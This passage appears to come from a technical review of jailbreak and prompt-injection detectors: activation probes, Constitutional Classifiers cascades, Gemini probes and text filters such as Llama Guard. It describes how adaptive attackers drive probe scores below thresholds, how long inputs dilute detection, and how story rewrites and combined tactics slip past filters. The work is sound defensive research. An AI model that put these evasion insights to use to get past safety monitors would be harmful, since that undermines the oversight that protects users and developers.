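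Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as blocked if the model refused or if its reply was truncated, repetitive or incoherent, and they don't say how many of the 78 blocked jailbreaks were of the second kind. Removing layers from a language model can damage its output for any prompt, though the 94 unaffected harmless prompts show that the damage was selective. They also don't report how many of the jailbreaks worked with all layers in place, or what happens when the model skips random layers. With only 100 harmless prompts tested, the true rate of disruption to such prompts could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%.

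The test didn't include kinds of attack that were absent from training. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, which consists mainly of personas, role play and direct orders to ignore the rules. The researchers left attacks such as PAIR for future work.

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through combined a persona with attempts to control the model's tone and format, often repeating these instructions throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that an attack can escape detection if it spreads its influence over many layers. For example, a prompt that scores 0.6 at every layer never reaches the threshold of 0.7. They propose adding up the evidence across layers, but have not tested this.

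### Following a prompt through the layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that uses activations from the whole sequence of layers. MTK keeps a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones.

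Suppose the closest reference prompts at one layer are harmful, harmful and harmless, in that order. The nearest harmless prompt then has rank 3. Over four layers, an ordinary question might have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and a jailbreak 3, 5, 2, 1. Both look harmless at the last layer, but the jailbreak's ranks are higher at the first two. In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts at each layer. An algorithm trained only on harmless sequences then flags unusual ones.

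MTK learns from no jailbreaks, so every attack in the tests was new to it. Across ten attacks on each of four models, its average AUROC was 0.940, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 cases. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 95% of the jailbreaks in one test on Llama 2 7B. It also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A quarter of its harmless reference prompts also sounded harmful, which must have helped. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors similar examples, their false alarms mostly fell, and so did the share of jailbreaks they caught.

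One of the ten attacks, SAA, appears to be the combined jailbreak that Ball and colleagues used on the Llama models. MTK's AUROC against it was between 0.938 and 0.961 on three models and 0.835 on Vicuna 7B, MTK's lowest result in all 40 cases. HiddenDetect, a detector that compares activations with a refusal direction, scored 0.088 on Llama 3 8B, which means that a random harmless prompt received a higher suspicion score than a random jailbreak 91% of the time. The attack's instructions not to refuse may cause this by weakening the refusal signal, but the study can't confirm that explanation because it doesn't test the parts of SAA separately. The ten attacks also include translation into Zulu, but none relies mainly on a cipher.

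The plain harmful prompts in the reference set and the requests behind the attacks partly came from the same dataset, AdvBench, which could have made detection easier. This overlap probably doesn't explain the results. In a separate test on Llama 2, replacing the AdvBench reference prompts with harmful prompts from another dataset raised the AUROC with two of three sets of harmless prompts and lowered it with the third.

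Zhang and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers with full access to the model and the detector. Each attacker added a string of characters to the request and adjusted the string to elicit a harmful answer without triggering the detector. The next table gives the share of these prompts that each detector caught and the estimated share that jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

| Detector | What it reads | Caught, Llama 2 7B | Escaped, Llama 2 7B | Caught, Vicuna 7B | Escaped, Vicuna 7B |
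|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| HSF | Last layer, with a small classifier | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | One layer, with a learned safe region | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| MTK | Ranks at every layer | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

The shares that escaped are the attack success rate multiplied by the share of prompts the detector missed, which assumes the two are unrelated. On Llama 2, for example, the share is 0.72 × (1 − 0.76), or about 17%. If every prompt that MTK missed were a successful jailbreak, it would be 24%.

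MTK's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The attackers improved their prompts by calculating how small changes would affect the detector's score, which works only if the score changes smoothly. MTK uses ranks, which jump from one whole number to the next, so the attackers had to optimise a substitute, such as the distance to the harmless reference prompts. An attacker could avoid this problem by trying many prompts and keeping those with the lowest actual MTK scores.

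The threshold is another obstacle to practical use because it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary prompts, fifty times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for.

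## Activation probes in deployed systems

Companies that serve the public need detectors with a much lower false-positive rate than MTK's 5%. The detectors must also use little compute, because every conversation passes through them. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes built to meet these requirements. Both teams got their best results by pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text.

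### The text-only version of 2025

Anthropic's system began as two text filters, one for requests and one for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained. The researchers started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and replies to fit the rules. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, then fine-tuned a language model for each filter on the results. The reply filter updates its score after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

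The researchers first tested a very strict prototype. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to, but the researchers traced this to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. However, Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, counts one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

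An improved version was practical. The researchers built test attacks by combining known techniques, as the h4rm3l search does, and kept some techniques out of the training data. Attacks that used these unseen techniques succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone, but less than 5% with the classifiers in place. The classifiers also got better as the training data covered more kinds of transformation, which supports training on varied attacks.

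In return, the model refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and cost 23.7% more to run. Human attackers spent all their thousands of hours on the prototype, so the best evidence of safety came from a different system than the evidence of low cost.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Separate filters for prompts and replies could miss attacks, because a prompt can set up a private code in which a harmful reply looks innocent by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both filters with the exchange classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++. It judges the prompt first, then the reply together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

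They paid people to attack each design and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on a list of key details. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a rebuilt version of the 2025 system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, or about half as many per attempt.

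Reading the prompt and reply together may not explain all of this improvement. The rebuilt system used a fairly small model to check replies, while the exchange classifier uses a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, for the whole exchange. The larger model also made the new design 50% more expensive.

### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which either blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm in the first stage adds only some extra computation, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

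The cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic that the first one passes on. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ = 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or less than half the cost of using the strong classifier on everything. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The newer strong classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

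A cascade can also miss attacks that its stronger second classifier would have caught, because that classifier runs only on exchanges that the lightweight first one flags. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those. The cascade then blocks 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of attacks, whereas the second stage would block 95% if it ran on every exchange and caught attacks at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

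In the example, the first stage uses 0.33 of the 0.43 total units of compute, or 77%. Any further large saving had to come from that stage, so the researchers turned to probes, which take almost no compute to run.

### How the probe scores a conversation

Anthropic had tried reusing activations the year before. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), the best method added as much computation as one extra layer of the model. It performed slightly better than a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

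The newer probe is linear. At each token t it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

As in Tsatsos's probe, W holds the learned weights and b is a constant, but ψₜ joins the activations from every layer instead of one. The raw score zₜ is called a logit, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

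A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training the researchers average the logits over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M

They found that M = 16 worked well and that much shorter or longer windows did worse. With M = 4, for example, four tokens that score −4, −4, 8 and −4 average −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. Without averaging, the third token alone would give more than 99.9%. Four tokens that each score 2 still average 2, or 88%, so averaging dampens a single spike but preserves a steady signal.

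When the system is in use, it replaces this window with a moving average,

new average = α · zₜ + (1 − α) · old average

where α is a fixed fraction. The system then has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Training on labels for whole conversations

Each training label describes a whole conversation, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless questions about chemistry, and only one later turns to weapons. An ordinary training method would label the shared opening harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's scores for the opening towards 50%.

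Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. The loss that training minimises is

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the estimated probability of harm. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

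Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, and the loss is 0.07. With equal weights the loss would be 1.74, mostly because the low scores during the harmless opening would be penalised. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be 3.02, because nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken score of 3. The probe can therefore give low scores until something harmful appears, but a mistaken high score at any point produces a large loss. This matches how the system works, since one flag is enough to stop a reply.

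### The test on 7,000 human attacks

The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. The classifiers' training data included nothing from these people. The researchers compared the probe with the two text classifiers from their cascade, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on a model about a third of its size. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

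The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the Haiku classifier. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% with activations from all layers, and higher with fewer layers. The averaging and the weighted loss each helped, and they worked best together. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, a weakness that the WildChat threshold doesn't reveal.

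The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared, so attacks may have succeeded somewhat more often than reported. They also used attacks that were already written, so the test can't show how the probe performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Anthropic argues in its summary that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, but this experiment does not test that claim.

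### Why independent errors matter

The best detector in the test averaged the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier. It did much better than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, apparently because the probe and the text classifier tend to make mistakes on different attacks.

Take 1,000 jailbreaks and two detectors that each miss 100 of them, or 10%. The system blocks a jailbreak if either detector flags it, so a jailbreak gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 10% of the 100 that the first one missed, and 10 jailbreaks get through:

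0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If both detectors miss exactly the same jailbreaks, all 100 get through and the second detector adds nothing. Real pairs usually fall in between. When both miss 10% and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

which gives 3.7% for ρ = 0.3 and 8.2% for ρ = 0.8. A mediocre detector with unusual errors can therefore be more useful than a better one that fails on the same attacks as the detector already in place.

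Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of detectors ranked the attacks. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same exchanges. This shows that the probe's errors are more independent than a second text classifier's, but not that they are fully independent.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from reading activations. The probe uses Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier uses, and a text classifier based on that model might also have made different mistakes. Although such a classifier would take a lot of compute to run, comparing it with the probe would help separate the effect of reading activations from the effect of using a larger model.

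The cascade also limits the benefit of independence, because the text classifier can correct the probe only on exchanges that the probe passes on. An attack that keeps the probe's score very low never reaches the text classifier.

Even so, on the test exchanges, a cascade with the probe as its first stage was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. Since the text classifier accounts for nearly all of the computation, it must have run on only about 1% of the traffic used in that estimate.

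### Results from real traffic and new attacks

The production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

With a threshold of 0, for example, a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −3 would give a total of −0.8, and the reply would continue. With the same probe score and a classifier score of 2, the total would be 1.45, and the system would block the reply.

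In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those passed on. Most of the saving follows from the cost formula. With c₁ close to 0 and e = 0.055, the cost is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. In its summary, Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

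The table compares the four designs. Costs are relative to the rebuilt 2025 system.

| Design | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

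The system with the probe clearly uses much less compute, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 system, the drop is about a third, and both text-only designs that judge whole exchanges refused less than the system with the probe. The 0.05% includes refusals of any truly harmful requests in the traffic, so the false-positive rate may be slightly lower.

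The evidence that the probe made the system safer is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable per attempt as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 48%. If it were as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 system, that chance would still be about 12%. Between campaigns, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, and the designs protected different Claude models. The results do suggest that the final system, which used much less compute, was not obviously easier to break.

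Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, but paid testing can miss such attacks. Testers in the same programme had found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of text classifiers that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Boundary Point Jailbreaking had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute believed it was the first automated attack to do so.

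### Longer inputs and the Gemini probes

Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied much longer inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then hid harmful requests at the start, near the end or at the very end of huge collections of code. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

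The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the average is

(100 × 5 − 99,900 × 1)/100,000 ≈ −0.99

and the same request gets through. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt and suffers from a similar problem.

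Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but gives a long prompt more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each position has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm 0.2% of the time if it has 200 positions and about 63% of the time if it has 100,000.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The next table compares it with other probes and with two Gemini models prompted to classify the text.

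| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
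| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe performed well on short attacks but missed almost nine in ten long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would have been badly misleading. Text classifiers can fail in the same way, as the results for Flash Lite show.

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because their activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe came close to the same result without any long training examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried roughly 2,500 designs and found another probe that worked about as well.

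The linear probe with a moving average resembles Anthropic's, and it wrongly flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe may not do the same, since it uses every layer and its training specifically penalises confident false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also note that they had tuned their training for more complicated probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did much worse than a standard linear method. The result is still a reason to test Anthropic's design on inputs far longer than 20,000 tokens.

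### Where the Gemini probes and language models differ

When Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks that alter the text by a fixed rule, the selected probe missed 2.4% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro instead rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. The researchers kept only stories that still led to harmful answers, so the rewriting had not made the requests harmless. The probe outperformed Flash only on the fixed-rule jailbreaks, which fits Anthropic's finding that probes and language models make different errors.

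Google's cascade uses this difference in a slightly different way from Anthropic's. The probe accepts prompts that score below a threshold τ₁ and flags those that score above a second threshold τ₂, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities might prefer a different detector.

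The Gemini probes read only the user's side of the conversation, while Anthropic's probe also reads the model's reply. The difference could matter for attacks such as CodeAttack, where Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm were weak in the prompt and grew stronger once the model began to answer. Kramár and colleagues call probing replies an important next step. Their findings have already guided Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini, but they report that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

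### Later systems and the limits of coverage

Anthropic still used a similar design in July 2026. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 for cyberattacks and passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained to classify them. Layers like these may help explain why no attack in FAR.AI's July test was universal against Claude Fable 5.

A low refusal rate in one system doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next, because the developer decides how much to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted many false positives because it considered the model's biology abilities unusually dangerous. In August it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless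 uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

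## Activation classifiers and text filters tested on the same attacks

Anthropic and Google compared their probes with text classifiers mostly on attacks that people or programs had already written. The results of such comparisons depend on what each detector trained on and how much the attacker can find out about it. An attack is known if the detector's training data included attacks from the same source, unseen if it did not, and adaptive if the attacker adapts it in response to the detector. Studies from 2026 cover all three kinds of attack, and the ranking of probes and text filters changes from one kind to another.

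### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers often test a detector on examples held out from the datasets they used to train it. A probe can pass such a test without learning much about attacks. If every harmless example is an office email and every attack is a role-play prompt, a probe that only distinguishes emails from role play would score perfectly, but it would also wrongly flag a role-play prompt about baking bread.

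Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text. After merging two very similar datasets, Fomin trained a linear probe on 16 of the remaining 17, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every dataset had been the test set (leave-one-dataset-out testing). The probe read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message.

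The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training data included examples from every dataset, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated the lower figure, which pools scores from 17 probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But there is also direct evidence that the probe learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the dataset reveals the label, and a classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time.

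Fomin tried to remove this information by deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best separated the datasets. This lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

Results on individual datasets varied widely. The probe caught 90.8% of harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Reading the activations four tokens later raised the HarmBench figure to 65% but cut detection of injections hidden in emails from 71% to 29%. The same method caught 98.9% of another set of injections on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen3.5 2B.

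An unseen dataset can still contain a familiar kind of attack, so Fomin also left whole categories out of the training data. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The training data apparently still included datasets of mixed attacks, some of which contain jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues ran a stricter test of unseen methods, and their probes lost most of their advantage over guessing.

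### Detection at equal false-positive rates

Fomin compared the probe with two text filters from Meta, always on unseen datasets. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2 and 28.9% for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, while the probe caught 69.7%.

However, the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard and 3.0% for Llama Guard. Fomin therefore raised the probe's threshold to match each filter's false-positive rate. The table includes a third comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B read each prompt as text and labelled it safe or unsafe.

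| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Injections hidden in other text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

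At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught almost twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard. At 0.4%, which is closer to Anthropic's target of 0.1%, Prompt Guard caught more than twice as many as the probe. The Prompt Guard result contradicts the claim in Fomin's summary that probes lead on hidden injections at matched false-positive rates.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of reading activations, because both detectors use the same model. They caught about the same share of jailbreaks, but the judge caught far more plain harmful requests. The probe's large lead on hidden injections depends partly on how Fomin worded the judge's instructions. In a separate test of four versions of the instructions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of such injections, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

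The comparison controls only the probe's training data. Meta may have trained its filters on some of these datasets, in which case the filters would have been trained on attacks that were new to the probe. The filters also differ in purpose. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content and Prompt Guard to detect attempts to manipulate a model, so Prompt Guard's low score on plain harmful requests is expected.

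The jailbreak category contains only two datasets. One is WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, whose adversarial prompts combine several tactics. The other is a set of jailbreaks in several languages. The probe classified 78.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts correctly and 55.8% of the multilingual ones. The WildJailbreak result suggests that a probe can recognise many combined attacks from a source it didn't train on, but Fomin gives no matched comparison with the filters for that dataset alone.

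### Text filters on plain and combined prompts

In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested the text filters on a much larger collection of combined prompts. They applied 912 sets of tactics from WildJailbreak to each of 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify both the plain requests and the combined prompts. The table shows three categories of cyberattack.

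| Category | Prompts in each version | Plain requests judged safe | Combined prompts judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a backdoor | 922 | 8 (0.9%) | 445 (48.3%) |
| Stealing data | 2,760 | 8 (0.3%) | 1,212 (43.9%) |
| Denial of service | 3,654 | 1,681 (46.0%) | 1,918 (52.5%) |

The plain and combined sets are the same size, so the rise isn't due to a larger number of combined prompts. But the plain sets appear to repeat a few requests many times. The 922 backdoor prompts are 912 + 10, which suggests 912 copies of one request and ten others. By the same reasoning, most of the data-theft prompts come from three requests and most of the denial-of-service prompts from four. The experiment therefore shows how hundreds of disguises affect the classification of a few requests, and the results for other requests could be quite different.

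Some combined prompts may also no longer convey the harmful request, so "safe" would be the right verdict for them. Hossain and colleagues scored every prompt with a formula that penalises losing the original meaning and stating the harm too openly. Only 24,220 of 114,912 prompts (21%) reached the top two of four quality bands.

Unlike Llama Guard, Prompt Guard flagged more of the combined prompts than the plain ones. Its larger version flagged 2,102 of the 114,912 plain prompts (1.8%) and 68,992 of the combined ones (60.0%). The tactics that hid the harmful subject from Llama Guard evidently made the attempt to manipulate the model easier for Prompt Guard to detect. A developer could therefore gain a lot by running two text filters with different purposes, even without a probe. However, Hossain and colleagues didn't apply the same tactics to harmless requests, so Prompt Guard may have flagged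 only the style.

None of these attacks was adaptive. Hossain and colleagues applied every set of tactics to every request, whatever the filters' verdicts.

### An attack aimed at a probe

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections that tell a company's customer-service chatbot to ignore its instructions. To find where in the model an attack takes effect, they took cases where Qwen3-4B had obeyed an attack and replaced its activations at one layer with the average from cases where it had resisted. This rarely changed the outcome before layer 19 of 36, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about nine times in ten.

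Layer 24 was also the best of the three layers tested for detecting attacks. The layer-24 probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a test whose harmless questions used words typical of attacks, compared with 0.888 for a probe at layer 1. The layer-24 probe also detected every attack in each of five disguises, including Base64 and altered spellings such as "br34d". The layer-1 probe detected only 13.3% of the attacks with altered spelling. These results support the argument that a model's activations can reveal what a disguise hides in the text, at least when an attack uses only one disguise.

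A ready-made text classifier had an AUROC of only 0.709 on the same test. But Wen and colleagues had trained the probe on attacks against this chatbot, while the text classifier's developers had trained it on other data that probably didn't include such attacks.

The researchers then simulated an attacker with full access to the model and the probe, who changed the prompts to lower the probe's score while still getting the model to obey them. With both classifiers set to flag 5% of harmless questions, the probe's recall (the share of attacks it caught) fell from 1.00 to 0.475. The text classifier's recall fell only from 0.625 to 0.600, so it now caught more attacks than the probe. These recall figures are all multiples of 1/40, so the test may have used only 40 attacks, in which case the text classifier missed just one more than before.

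The text classifier's steady result suggests that changes designed to evade one detector may have little effect on another. It doesn't show that text filters are harder to attack, because the attacker never tried to evade the text classifier. That classifier missed 40% of the altered attacks, so a system that blocked anything either detector flagged would let at most 40% through, or 21% if the detectors' errors were independent. The combined false-positive rate could be as high as 10%. An attacker who knew about both detectors could also try to evade both. Wen and colleagues recommend using their probe to supplement other defences.

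### Eighty-nine plain requests and no adaptive attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran adaptive attacks against seven safeguards, including probes and text filters, one at a time. The safeguards protected Vicuna 7B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak, and the attacks started from 100 harmful requests. For each request, an automated attacker with knowledge of the safeguard in place searched for a version that would get past it. The next table shows the share of prompts that each of four safeguards blocked. The guard model is a text classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both the request and the reply, and the likelihood filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

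| Safeguard | Plain requests | Same attack string added to every request | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Over three runs, the middle-layer probe blocked none of 300 adaptively attacked prompts. A slightly lower threshold would not have helped much. The attack lowered the probe's score by an average of 66.4 points, and the highest-scoring attacked prompt reached only −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. Attacks succeeded 73% of the time with the probe, 74% with no safeguard, and 3% with the guard model.

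The test was somewhat harder on the probe, because the attacker could check every candidate prompt against it. The guard model takes much more computation to run, so the attacker could check prompts against it only occasionally. The results were very different for a second attacker, which used a language model to rewrite the requests and tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. It succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, 21% with the probe and 19% with the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the first attacker's prompts still looked like jailbreaks, while the second attacker's rewrites looked harmless to the guard model. A text filter that stops one adaptive attacker may therefore do little against another.

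These comparisons may slightly understate what the safeguards contributed. Each search against a safeguard started from prompts found in an earlier search without one, so it had more chances to succeed. The automated judge missed some successful attacks. When one of the researchers relabelled a sample of mostly difficult cases, the success rates rose by up to 6 percentage points, which doesn't affect the large gap between the probe and the guard under the first attack.

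On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. But without any safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so the probe mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. The number of blocked prompts can therefore greatly overstate how many harmful answers a detector prevents.

MTK, the detector that follows a prompt through every layer, did better in its developers' tests, catching most adaptive attacks on the same two models. Those tests used a different attack, so they don't show that MTK would have withstood this one.

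### A threshold that fits only one kind of text

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to flag about 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts that a benchmark pairs with its harmful ones, and 15% of prompts from OR-Bench, which sound harmful but aren't.

Even a moderate shift in scores can have this effect. If the scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve, the threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The same threshold would flag 26% of another kind of text if its average score were only about 1.7 standard deviations higher. The problem isn't visible in the AUROC, which was 0.933 on the benchmark where the probe flagged 26% of harmless prompts.

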